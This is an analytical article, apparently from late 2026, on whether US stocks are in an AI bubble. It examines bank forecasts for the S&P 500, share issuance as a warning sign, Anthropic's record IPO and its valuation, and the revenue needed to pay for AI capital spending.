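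The bank's economists also warn that companies often invest too much when competing in a market where the winner takes most of the business, and that cuts by the technology giants could spread quickly to their suppliers, according to 东方财富网's *德银全球展望* (2026), a Chinese report on the bank's outlook. They question whether some of the demand for computing comes from final customers, as 金融界's *AI撑增长、风险暗中发酵！德意志银行：2027年全球增速小幅升至3.5%* (2026) reports. New cloud companies have borrowed heavily and rely on a few large customers and chip suppliers. If their income arrives later than their bills, they may have to cut spending. Jim Reid, the bank's head of macro research, says technological revolutions rarely pay off without overinvestment along the way, according to Innes (2026) in *Deutsche Bank's 2027 Outlook*.

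UBS is cautious too, although it expects profits to grow by about 15% in 2027. It says AI projects have become riskier to finance and carry out, and that high expectations have made the market more sensitive to disappointing earnings. It thinks investors are already asking whether AI investment can support profits into 2028, when Redwood expects that investment to fall. Wells Fargo set the same target of 8,200, partly because investors had become so gloomy that its sentiment measure signaled a buy in October. It still rates the economic backdrop as negative.

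Bank of America is the least optimistic of the banks in the table. It worries that companies are selling more shares and buying back fewer, but Deutsche Bank thinks investors can absorb the new supply.

### Interests and past accuracy

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the lead underwriters of Anthropic's listing, published their 2027 targets in the week before the shares began trading. Underwriters earn fees from share sales, which are easier to arrange when investors expect prices to rise. But the timing is weak evidence of bias because banks publish their outlooks every November, and the two banks' target of 8,700 is only about 1% above the Reuters survey average. Asset managers such as Federated Hermes also have a reason to sound hopeful, because they charge fees on the money clients keep invested. Capital Economics has an incentive too, because it benefits from making predictions that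 clients remember.

The banks' targets usually imply a gain, as all 11 in the Reuters survey did. Since shares rise in most years, a bank that always forecasts a gain will often get the direction right, but its forecast won't help investors spot the years when shares fall. Ro considers one-year targets close to pointless, because yearly returns normally vary so widely and few forecasters have predicted them consistently.

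The targets for 2026 show that a forecast can go wrong even when profits beat expectations. In November 2025 Deutsche Bank predicted that the S&P 500 would end 2026 at 8,000, with earnings of $320 per share, while HSBC predicted 7,500, according to Reuters (2025). FXStreet's *S&P 500* (2026) reported that Deutsche Bank was still predicting 8,000 in June 2026. Earnings are now on course for $362 per share, but in early December the index was about 9% below Deutsche Bank's target and within about 3% of HSBC's. Deutsche Bank's forecast implied that the index would trade at 25 times earnings, and it was trading at 20. Two banks' targets for a single year can't establish how accurate such targets are in general, but Deutsche Bank's miss came from the earnings multiple, which is also what the banks disagree about for 2027.

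Deutsche Bank's new forecast also depends on a strong rally in December. The bank predicts a gain in the high single digits during 2027, so to reach 9,000 the index would have to start the year at about 8,300, roughly 14% above its level on 4 December. Without that rally, the index would have to gain more than 20% in 2027.

Strong profits would not guarantee such a gain either. The S&P 500's multiple of the current year's earnings fell by about a seventh between November 2025 and early December 2026. If it fell by another seventh, and companies still earned the $430 a share that Deutsche Bank expects, the index would end 2027 at about 7,400.

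## Whether share sales signal the end of a boom

Maher and Reilly both used share issuance to judge how close the boom was to ending. Forecasters watch issuance because it shows what managers do with their own company's shares, and managers usually know more about the company than the people buying its shares.

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor, calls companies "the smart money". In *Bubble Watch, Part 1*, he suggests judging whether Nvidia's shares are too expensive by watching what the company does rather than asking its chief executive, because executives nearly always call their own shares cheap. Managers should buy back shares if they think they are cheap and sell new ones if they think they are expensive. He adds that companies also sell shares for many other reasons, so nobody can infer managers' opinions from the figures alone.

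Issuance may also push prices down directly. The investor Bob Elliott points out that buyers of the new shares must either sell other assets or borrow, according to Peck and Phillips (2026) in *Oh, Gluts!*. Many people bought Nvidia and other suppliers partly because they could not buy OpenAI or Anthropic, and they may now sell those shares to buy the AI companies themselves. When a large company joins an index, the funds that track the index must sell a little of everything else to buy its shares. Nasdaq and FTSE Russell changed their rules to admit the new AI companies quickly, but S&P Dow Jones Indices kept its 12-month wait, as Wittenstein and Ren (2026) reported in *AI’s mega stock deals raise specter of more shares than buyers*. Funds that track the S&P 500 therefore don't have to buy the new shares yet.

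### Gross and net issuance

Suppose companies sell $500 billion of new shares in one year and buy back $800 billion. Gross issuance is $500 billion, but net issuance is minus $300 billion, so investors as a group end the year with fewer shares and more cash. The next year, companies again sell $500 billion but buy back only $300 billion. Gross issuance is unchanged, but net issuance rises to $200 billion, and investors as a group have to put that much cash into shares.

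Capital Economics treats gross issuance as the warning sign, whereas Lamont uses net issuance. Maher's remark about falling sales of new shares seems to refer to gross issuance. If so, he could be right even if net issuance stayed high, because companies could also cut their buybacks.

Capital Economics cites two precedents, the dotcom bubble and the 2020-21 bubble in unprofitable technology companies. *AI and the return of US equity supply* (Mahtani and Morgan, 2026), a paper from the asset manager Ninety One, reports that 856 companies went public in the United States in 1999 and 2000, and that their shares rose by an average of 64.6% on the first day. IPOs raised about $65 billion a year then, up from an average of $25 billion from 1990 to 1998. Investors who bought those shares did worse than the market for years.

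### What companies sold in 2026

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, raised more in June 2026 than all those companies did in a typical year of the dotcom peak, though the market is now far larger. The News International's *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs flood US stock market with new supply* (2026) puts the sale at $85.7 billion, and The Bull's *Anthropic IPO Nearing?* (2026) puts it at $86.2 billion.

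Lamont's figure for the same listing is $2.2 trillion, because he counts the full market value of a newly listed company. SpaceX had planned to sell about 4% of its stock, and 4% of $2.2 trillion is $88 billion, so the figures are consistent. Investors had to find only the smaller amount in cash in June. The $2.2 trillion also includes the shares of founders, employees and early backers, who may sell later or never.

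Reuters' *Giant AI stock listings undercut key source of support for US stocks* (2026) reports that net issuance, as measured by the Federal Reserve, rose from $205.1 billion in the first quarter to $612.8 billion in the second, mostly because of SpaceX. Peck and Phillips make clear that these are yearly rates, so companies actually raised about $153 billion, net of buybacks, between April and June, about $100 billion more than in the first quarter. The Federal Reserve's series, which covers non-financial companies, had been mostly negative since 2000 and reached a low of minus $1.18 trillion, also at a yearly rate, in late 2023.

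Miller (2026), in *US Equity Issuance Looks to Surge*, reports a June forecast from JPMorgan that can be set beside these totals.

| Measure of US net issuance | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, yearly rate | April to June 2026 | $612.8 billion |
| Federal Reserve, money raised in the quarter | April to June 2026 | about $153 billion |
| Lamont, with SpaceX at full market value | 12 months to 12 November 2026 | $2.4 trillion |
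| Lamont, without SpaceX | 12 months to 12 November 2026 | $192 billion |
| JPMorgan forecast | 2026 | about $200 billion |
| JPMorgan forecast | 2027 | more than $1.2 trillion |

Companies already on the stock market have been selling shares too. In June, Alphabet set out to raise about $85 billion, mostly in the open market, after two decades without issuing shares. Oracle planned to raise $20 billion from shares and another $20 billion from debt. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* that Meta announced plans to raise nearly $98 billion. He also reports Lamont's count for the Magnificent Seven, which bought back $144 billion more in shares than they issued in the year to November 2024 and have now issued $276 billion more than they bought back.

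That is more than the $192 billion for the whole market without SpaceX, so on Lamont's figures all other US companies together still bought back about $84 billion more in shares than they issued. A few giant companies drove the 2026 surge, whereas hundreds of companies rushed to sell shares in 1999 and 2021. Lamont calls how to treat SpaceX a "tough" question. He doubts that one company can make a wave, but thinks that when a few companies dominate a market, they might dominate its waves too.

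### From a surge to a fall

In March 2026 Capital Economics warned about rising issuance. It said issuance had not yet reached the extremes of earlier booms, but that several very large IPOs would probably raise it soon. By June Ma described a "dash for cash", and in September Reilly reported an issuance boom, but in November Maher saw issuance falling.

These warnings can describe a single sequence of events. Companies sell shares because prices are high, and when the early sales go well, more companies follow. Eventually investors have bought as much as they want at those prices, so companies have to accept less or postpone their sales, and issuance and share prices fall together. In Goldman Sachs' *Is the Surge in US IPOs a Warning Sign for Investors?* (2026), Lamont similarly said that companies would keep issuing shares until the price went down.

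Some evidence from the autumn fits the last step. On 21 October, Chittum (2026) reported more bad news for IPOs in *Is Anthropic the IPO market's last hope for 2026?* and wondered whether Anthropic could reverse the trend. In November, Bank of America's survey found that fund managers had made their biggest one-month cut in technology holdings since 2006. By then, technology and chip companies and AI cloud providers had sold or priced more than $300 billion of new shares, according to The Information's *How Much More AI Stock Can the Market Absorb?*

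But a fall in issuance after June is weak evidence by itself that the boom is ending. SpaceX's IPO was the largest on record, so the months after it were almost certain to look quieter. Other companies may also have waited to avoid competing with Anthropic for buyers. Share prices had been falling since early October, which would make companies less willing to sell whether or not the boom was over. The latest Federal Reserve figures stop at the end of June, so they don't cover the fall Maher described.

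Share prices would help explain a fall in issuance. If investors have become less willing to buy shares, companies should be cancelling sales or cutting the price of their shares. If companies need less money, for example because their cash flow has improved, issuance would fall while share prices stayed steady or rose. Only the first case would give Capital Economics good grounds for its claim.

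If share issuance recovered while prices rose, that would count against Maher even more clearly. JPMorgan's forecast implies that net issuance will be about six times as large in 2027 as in 2026. If companies sold that much and the S&P 500 still rose, the fall in issuance in autumn 2026 would have been only a pause. Capital Economics could reply that the surge had started again, but if both rising and falling issuance count as signs of the end, the claim needs a deadline to be testable. The firm does give one, since it expects the bubble to begin bursting in 2027.

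History gives less support to Reilly's idea that heavy issuance comes only months before a peak. Mahtani and Morgan note that Netscape, an early web browser maker, went public in 1995, five years before the bear market that began in 2000. Lamont told Goldman Sachs in July that waves of share sales can last for years, as they did in Japan and in the 1990s, so a wave may mark the beginning of a bubble more than its end.

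### Lamont changes his mind

In late 2025 Lamont, like his firm, took the lack of heavy share issuance as evidence against a bubble. O'Mahony reports in *A $350bn Anthropic IPO doesn’t make this a bubble* that only one of the five largest US companies was then issuing shares, and that Lamont called net issuance "arguably the single best predictor of long-term stock returns". In *Waiting for the IPO wave*, Lamont took the "comatose" market for new listings as a sign that a bubble had not formed, "at least not yet".

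Lamont now puts the chance that the US stock market is already in an AI bubble at 70%. He looks for four signs: overvaluation, widespread belief in a bubble, heavy share issuance and new money flowing in. Issuance was the one he had not seen, and he now thinks all four are more or less present. He also thinks shares have become more overvalued because long-term interest rates, after inflation, rose by about one percentage point during the year.

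His change of mind deserves some weight because he had said in advance what would persuade him. But the size of the change in issuance depends on how he counts SpaceX. In Acadian Asset Management's *The smart money is selling equity*, he puts net issuance over the past 12 months at 3.1% of the market's value, still below the peaks of 1999-2000 and 2021. Without SpaceX it would be about 0.25%. He expected Anthropic's listing to lift his measure above its 2021 peak, but that too depends on counting all of a newly listed company's shares, including those nobody has sold.

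Lamont doesn't claim to know why companies are selling shares. They may think the shares are overpriced, or they may need the money for data centres, and he told Lichtenberg that it "could be both". The second explanation is plausible for Alphabet and Meta, whose spending plans are enormous. But even that explanation isn't very comforting. Lamont points out that heavy investment and heavy share issuance also coincided in the railway booms of the 1800s and in the late 1990s, and shareholders did badly after each.

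Lamont and Maher would interpret a successful Anthropic listing in opposite ways. For Maher, weak demand would have signaled that the boom was ending. Lamont said that a success would make him more certain of a bubble, as would a wave of smaller IPOs, about five a week. Their views are compatible, because Lamont is asking whether a bubble exists and Maher when it will end, but someone who accepted both would have taken any result as a bad sign.

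### Whether investors can absorb the shares

UBS's *Record equity issuance shouldn't be a headwind for equity markets*, from June, makes the simplest case against worrying about share sales. The bank expected IPOs to raise $200 billion to $350 billion in 2026, and sales by already listed companies to raise perhaps another $400 billion. Both would be records in dollars. But together they would equal about 1% of the US stock market's value of about $72 trillion, a share UBS called only slightly above the long-run average.

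UBS also said that companies had bought back $1.2 trillion of shares over the previous 12 months, and it expected them to buy back slightly more in 2026 than they issued. That forecast now looks doubtful, because the Federal Reserve's figures for net issuance were positive in both of the first two quarters, and Lamont's are positive even without SpaceX. UBS's comparison with the size of the market has held up better.

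Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies IPOs, is similarly relaxed. He told Goldman Sachs that US companies have lately paid shareholders about $600 billion a year in dividends and $1 trillion in buybacks. Shareholders have to put that $1.6 trillion somewhere, and even the giant IPOs need only a fraction of it. But he expects buybacks to be lower in 2026, partly because some of the technology companies that used to buy back the most shares have started selling them. If these companies pay out less cash while selling more shares, investors will have less money available to buy a larger supply of stock.

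The larger test comes after the lock-up, a period following most IPOs when employees and early investors may not sell their shares. According to Goldman Sachs research that Wittenstein and Ren cite, large companies that list with less than 10% of their shares available to trade have on average about 46% available a year later. If SpaceX followed that pattern at a value of $2.2 trillion, about $900 billion more of its shares would become tradable. GMO estimates that sales by insiders at SpaceX and Anthropic could push US shares down by 15% to 20% over 30 months.

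Sales worth a few per cent of the market can have such a large effect only if prices react strongly to supply. Mahtani and Morgan take this idea from the economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen, who estimate that each dollar flowing into shares raises the value of the market by about five dollars. Pension funds, insurers and index funds hold most US shares and keep fairly fixed proportions of their money in them, so few investors step in when prices move. If the effect works equally in reverse, $250 billion of new shares would lower the value of a $75 trillion market by about 1.7%. SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI might together be worth $4 trillion, and if 70% of their shares came to market, the same calculation would give a fall of about 19%, close to GMO's estimate.

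That calculation probably overstates the danger. Shareholders may not sell their shares when they become tradable, and an employee who sells SpaceX stock may put the money back into the market by buying other shares, unlike a company that sells shares to pay for a data centre. Lamont adds that the number of technology shares grew by 3% to 5% a year for several years in the 1990s without stopping the rise in prices. He accepts that enough supply would bring prices down, but says nobody knows how much it would take.

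Mahtani and Morgan use share issuance to forecast returns over a decade but decline to predict when the boom will end. By their estimate, the shrinking supply of shares added about 0.7% a year to US returns between 2015 and 2025, or roughly 7% over the period. At the height of the dotcom bubble, new shares reduced returns by as much as 10% a year. They forecast that US shares will return 2.7% a year over the next ten years if recent trends in supply continue, 0.2% if supply grows at its average pace of the past century, and minus 2.2% if it grows as it did from 1995 to 2005. The lowest forecast assumes a decade of bubble-era issuance, which seems unlikely if investor demand falls as soon as Maher expects.

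### Issuance and later returns

Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler carried out the best-known academic test in *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2000). They did not use the total value of share sales. They measured how much of the money that companies raised came from shares and how much from debt:

equity share = new shares sold ÷ (new shares sold + new debt sold)

In "The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns" (2000), Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler studied the equity share, which is the proportion of new share and debt issues made up of shares. In US data from 1928 to 1997, a high equity share tended to come before a year of poor stock market returns, even after they allowed for other known predictors. They concluded that companies were timing the market by selling shares when the market as a whole was overpriced.

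Alexander Butler, Gustavo Grullon and James Weston disagreed in *Can Managers Forecast Aggregate Market Returns?* (2005), arguing that "pseudo-market timing" explained the result. If companies sell more shares whenever prices rise, the heaviest selling will, in hindsight, appear near the highest prices and be followed by poor returns, even if prices move at random and no manager foresaw anything. The same objection applies to the sequence of a surge and then a fall, because people can identify the top of a surge only after it has passed.

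Baker and Wurgler replied with Ryan Taliaferro in *Predicting Returns with Managerial Decision Variables* (2006). They simulated how large the bias could be and found it much too small to account for the equity share's predictive power. This answers the objection to the statistical link, but even a real link can be of little use for predicting returns in a single year. Ritter accepts that heavy issuance predicts low returns but says that, like most indicators, it works "about 52% of the time". UBS finds no consistent relationship between changes in IPO activity and later returns, though IPO activity is a narrower measure than the equity share.

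The equity share may also look less alarming in 2026 than the dollar totals, because AI companies have borrowed heavily too. A company that raises $20 billion from shares and $80 billion from bonds has an equity share of 20%. Lamont said in July that companies had issued a lot of AI-related debt and not much equity, which he took as a sign that shares were cheap compared with debt. He also said that if they began selling large amounts of both, he would suspect investors of overpaying for the companies as a whole, and would worry about bonds as well as shares.

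## Anthropic's listing as a test of demand

An IPO tests investors' appetite because they have to commit money at a stated price before the market has set one. The company first files a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It then announces a price range and a number of shares, and its executives and underwriters present the business to large investors on a tour called the roadshow. Investors respond by placing orders. The evening before trading starts, the company and the underwriters use those orders to set a single price, and the underwriters decide how many shares each investor gets. The next day the exchange matches buyers with sellers in an opening auction, after which the company no longer controls the price.

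Underwriters usually set the price a little below what they think investors would pay, so that the sale doesn't fail and the first buyers profit. A small rise on the first day is therefore normal.

### From the range to the final price

On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it would offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $64.35 billion at the top of the range. Lichtenberg noted that this was nearly twice what all US IPOs combined had raised in the third quarter. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that different terms given to banks the night before lasted only a few hours, and that the final offer was slightly smaller and lower-priced. The final offer reserved 20% of the shares for individual investors.

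The top of the range implied a value of about $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion investors had once discussed, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic targets up to $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote Bank, called this a reassessment "in a more challenging AI environment". She thought investors had begun to look at Anthropic's spending commitments as well as its revenue growth.

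Bloomberg reported on 12 November that investors had ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was offering. At $78 a share, those orders would be worth about $386 billion. The figure probably overstates real demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they want. But even if only a third of the orders were serious, they would have covered the offer twice.

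Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, kept the same price range and share count. The next evening Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and increased the offer to 980 million shares. The sale came to $81.3 billion, 26% more than the planned maximum. Selling more shares usually means accepting a lower price, so raising both suggests that demand was much stronger than the underwriters had planned for.

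Press reports give different totals for the sale because they count different things. The initial offering raised $81.3 billion, of which $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders, who sold 23.6 million shares. The underwriters also used their full option to buy another 147 million shares at $83, which brought the public sale to $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offer, which brought the total to $119.5 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees.

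The underwriters' option also affects how the shares trade. Underwriters normally sell the extra shares at the start. If the price then falls below the offer price, they can buy those shares back in the market, which supports the price. If it rises, they buy the shares from the company instead. Anthropic's underwriters had used their whole option by the morning of 20 November, after the shares closed well above $83 on their first day. They would therefore have had little reason to buy when the price fell below $83 the following week.

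### The first two weeks of trading

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the $83 offer price, and fell to about $97 within about half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They closed at $97.17, up 17% from the offer price but down 13% from the opening price.

A fall in the wider market can explain only part of Anthropic's drop from its opening price. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, rose more than 1% soon after Anthropic's shares opened. The index ended the day down 2.3%, but Anthropic's drop was several times larger. Many of the first buyers had probably missed out on shares at $83 and were willing to pay almost any price in the opening auction.

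The next morning the shares fell another 6% before regular trading began. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut*, saw this as a sign of growing doubt about the economics of AI. The shares fell close to $83 during the day but closed at $88.91. In the following week they fell as low as $73.85, 11% below the offer price and a third below the first trade.

Anthropic's shares then rose quickly. On 30 November they gained about 16% and closed at $106.45, their highest close up to then, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 3 December they reached $123.18, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives a closing price of $119.68. That close was 44% above the offer price and 7% above the first trade at $111.50. The S&P 500 rose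 by only about 6% between 20 November and 4 December, so a general recovery doesn't explain most of the rise.

### Why the published valuations differ

Within a day of the listing, news reports valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion, $1.5 trillion, $1.75 trillion and more than $2 trillion. All these figures are correct, but they are based on different share prices and share counts.

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. That number can include only existing shares, or it can be "fully diluted", which adds shares that employees may receive later through stock options and restricted stock. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found values from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion in the headlines of 10 November, all consistent with the same filing. The lower figure matches about 13.1 billion existing shares at $74, the middle of the price range,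 and the higher figure matches about 18 billion fully diluted shares at $78.

The same two counts reproduce the later figures:

| Share price | Value of existing shares (13.1 billion) | Fully diluted value (18 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00, offer price | $1.09 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| $111.50, first trade | $1.46 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| $97.17, first close | $1.27 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
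| $119.68, 3 December | $1.57 trillion | $2.15 trillion |

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives a valuation of $1.5 trillion, based on the fully diluted share count at the offer price. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion, which matches the value of existing shares at the first close, while *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (Gulf News, 2026) gives a fully diluted value of $1.75 trillion at the same close. The valuation exceeded $2 trillion only briefly on the first day, but the fully diluted value was above that level again by early December.

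Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* could mislead someone checking these sums. It listed 7.58 billion shares outstanding next to a market value of $1.27 trillion, which would imply a price of about $168 per share. But the share count apparently covers only Class A shares, the kind Anthropic sold to the public.

The fully diluted value is the safer choice for judging whether the shares are expensive. Employees will own a large part of the company once they receive their shares, and future profits will be divided among all the shares, including theirs. The fully diluted value may overstate the price somewhat, since some employees will leave before their shares are due.

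### Revenue, losses and commitments

Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. Its revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026 and $4.6 billion in all of 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Growth slowed sharply, however. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that revenue grew about 47% over the previous quarter, down from about 144% the quarter before. Those rates imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Growth also slowed in dollar terms, as Anthropic added about $6.9 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter but only $5.4 billion in the third.

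In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models had lost ground to those of OpenAI and other rivals. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If he is right, the third-quarter results are weak evidence about overall demand for AI, but they show how quickly customers can switch suppliers.

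Fortune reports that Anthropic also went from an operating profit in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. The loss was about 3% of revenue. Mowshowitz cites an earlier report of an 11% operating margin for the same quarter, but that figure was "adjusted", and adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, such as pay in shares.

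The net loss looks far worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, including $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rose, the shares the lenders could claim became worth more, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss, even though no cash left the business. Mowshowitz adds that the notes have in effect already become shares, so such losses should not keep recurring. The lenders' gain did come at the expense of other shareholders, who now own a smaller part of the company.

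The spending commitments matter more for the future. Fortune puts them at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Singh gives nearly $901 billion in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, and Mowshowitz had estimated roughly $800 billion in October. At the third-quarter pace, $895 billion is about 13 years of revenue. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion of cash before the listing, so with the new money Anthropic would have roughly $248 billion, a little over a quarter of its commitments. It will have to pay most of the rest from future revenue or raise more money.

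### What growth the price requires

Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, is $68 billion. Its fully diluted value was about 22 times that figure at the offer price and about 32 times at the 3 December price. Counting only existing shares, the multiples were 16 and 23.

An ordinary ratio depends on how profitable a company is:

value ÷ revenue = (value ÷ profit) × (profit ÷ revenue)

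The S&P 500 trades at about 20 times its companies' 2026 profits. If a mature Anthropic kept 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, and investors paid the same multiple, it would be worth five times its revenue. A valuation of $1.5 trillion would then require annual revenue of about $300 billion, or 4.4 times its current pace.

That would only preserve the value of the shares, and investors also want a return. For the shares to gain 10% a year for five years, the company would have to be worth about $2.4 trillion by the end. It would then need about $480 billion in annual revenue, so revenue would have to grow 48% a year if it issued no more shares. Starting from the 3 December share price, revenue would have to grow about 59% a year.

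Anthropic grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, so a growth rate of 48% a year is not absurd. The profit margin may be more doubtful, because the company was making an operating loss when it listed. With a margin of 10%, it would be worth only twice its revenue and would need about $1.2 trillion a year in revenue to give buyers at $83 the same return. New Constructs, a research firm, was much more pessimistic, saying in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, according to Constantin, or about twice its annualised revenue.

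### Whether the listing passed Maher's test

Maher called the listing "a key test" but, in the remarks Lichtenberg quoted, did not say what result would count as a failure. He wrote four days after Bloomberg reported heavy orders, so he may have been more interested in the final price and the trading that followed. Cutting the offer's price or size would have been the clearest sign of weakening demand. Anthropic instead raised both, days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia and while AI shares were falling.

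The terms make the demand look even stronger, because investors normally pay less for shares that give them so little influence. Public buyers get one vote per share, but a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the directors.

The low starting point weakens this evidence somewhat. A price above the range shows that investors wanted the shares more than the banks expected in early November, after expectations had fallen. The offer valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, a quarter less than the $2 trillion that investors had once discussed. Maher had written about appetite "at lofty valuations", so the offer price gives him some support. The price in early December gives him less, because it put the company above $2 trillion again.

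The private placement is poor evidence of ordinary demand. Its buyers were Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron, AMD and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, and several of them sell Anthropic equipment or computing power. Nvidia agreed to buy about $10 billion of shares. If Anthropic spends that money on Nvidia's chips, much of it will return to Nvidia as revenue, which gives Nvidia a reason to invest that a pension fund doesn't have.

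Estrada (2026) reports in *Anthropic sets a $1.4 trillion IPO target* that the seven companies had also promised their $26 billion by the time Anthropic announced the price range. They agreed to pay whatever price the public offer produced, so a higher price gave them fewer shares. Zinner reports that Google paid about $10 billion and that the further financing Anthropic could request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion, so Google's part was not wholly new support either. Even so, the placement was only 22% of the total, and the listing would still have been the largest on record without it.

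The small number of shares on sale is a better reason for caution. The public offer covered about 9% of Anthropic's existing shares, or 6% on the fully diluted count. The price in such a small sale reflects the views of the keenest buyers, but the market value applies that price to all the shares, including those nobody has tried to sell. Oreskovic also points out that Anthropic was the first listed company whose main business is developing frontier AI models. Investors who wanted shares in such a company had no other choice, so some may have paid more because of the scarcity.

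First-day gains are also a poor guide to how long a boom will last. They averaged almost 65% at the dotcom peak, but that boom still ended. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, close to SpaceX's 19% in June. SpaceX's value then fell from $2.1 trillion after its first day to about $1.95 trillion in mid-November, though that was still above its offer value of $1.77 trillion.

The listing therefore counts against Maher's reason more than against his conclusion. Investors were eager to buy new AI shares at a high price, and two weeks later they were paying even more. But strong demand for one company can coexist with weaker demand for others, especially if investors sold chipmakers' shares to buy Anthropic's. Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at TECHnalysis Research, called the debut "a critical step in reassuring the market" but also "just the beginning", according to Stan.

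Capital Economics does not seem to have commented publicly on the result by early December, though Maher may have given subscribers his view. Two further tests of demand should be harder to pass. The first is the end of Anthropic's 180-day lock-up, in about mid-May 2027 according to Google Finance. The second is OpenAI's listing, also planned for 2027, which would reduce the scarcity of AI shares that helped Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, but he has an interest in saying so because OpenAI plans to sell shares.

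## Whether AI revenue can pay for the investment

Redwood estimates that yearly AI revenue must grow tenfold by 2030, assuming hyperscalers spend about $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion or more in 2027. Ma reports that many forecasters expect hyperscalers to keep spending more than $1 trillion a year for several years after that.

Tenfold growth between 2026 and 2030 is about 78% a year. Revenue from "outside customers" excludes what a hyperscaler gains by using AI itself, for example when Meta sells more advertising because AI has improved its apps. Press accounts of the note give neither Redwood's starting figure nor her assumptions about costs, but simple arithmetic shows roughly what she must have assumed.

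### What $1 trillion a year has to earn

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on equipment that lasts five years, and investors want a return of 10% a year. The equipment then has to bring in a fixed sum each year, like a loan that a borrower repays in equal instalments:

yearly payback = amount spent × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the return and n is the equipment's life in years. The payback is about $264 billion a year, of which $200 billion writes off the equipment and $64 billion, on average, goes to investors. Companies must also pay for electricity, staff and repairs. If those costs take 40% of revenue, the equipment has to bring in $264 billion ÷ 0.6, or about $440 billion a year.

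| Equipment life | Revenue needed if 40% is left after running costs | If 60% is left | If 80% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1,010 billion | $670 billion | $500 billion |
| 5 years | $660 billion | $440 billion | $330 billion |
| 7 years | $510 billion | $340 billion | $260 billion |

These sums cover a single year's spending. If companies spend $1 trillion every year, they will have five years' worth of equipment running by the fifth year, and will need about $2.2 trillion of revenue a year. If equipment lasted three years instead of five, they would still need about $2.0 trillion a year, but would have to earn it with three-fifths as much equipment.

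Capex Watch's *The Trillion-Dollar Capex Bet* (2026), an interactive calculator, gives AI chips a life of three to five years and puts the industry's break-even revenue at $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year. Buildings last much longer than chips, so five years may be a little short as an average life for the two together.

A steady $1 trillion a year is close to what analysts expect. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $777 billion for 2026 and $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. But not all of that money is spent on AI. LPL Financial's *Imagining the Unthinkable for AI Investors* assumes that about half is, which would cut the revenue needed to $1.1 trillion.

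Anthropic's annualised revenue of $68 billion and OpenAI's of about $50 billion add up to $118 billion. That total would have to grow about ninefold to reach $1.1 trillion and nearly nineteenfold to reach $2.2 trillion. Other companies sell AI services too, so the true base is larger and the multiples are smaller. But adding all their sales would count some money twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic spend part of their revenue on renting computing power from cloud companies. Redwood's tenfold figure is plausible as an order of magnitude, and the best way to challenge it is to question how much of the spending is for AI.

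Bain, a consultancy, made a much larger estimate, that the industry will need $6 trillion of revenue a year by 2031 to support spending of up to $1.5 trillion a year, according to Bloomberg's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026). Bain used the same four-to-one ratio of revenue to spending in an earlier estimate, reported by DataCentreNews UK, that $500 billion of capital expenditure required $2 trillion of revenue. The ratio in the example above is 2.2 to one, but it would be four to one if only a third of revenue were left after running costs.

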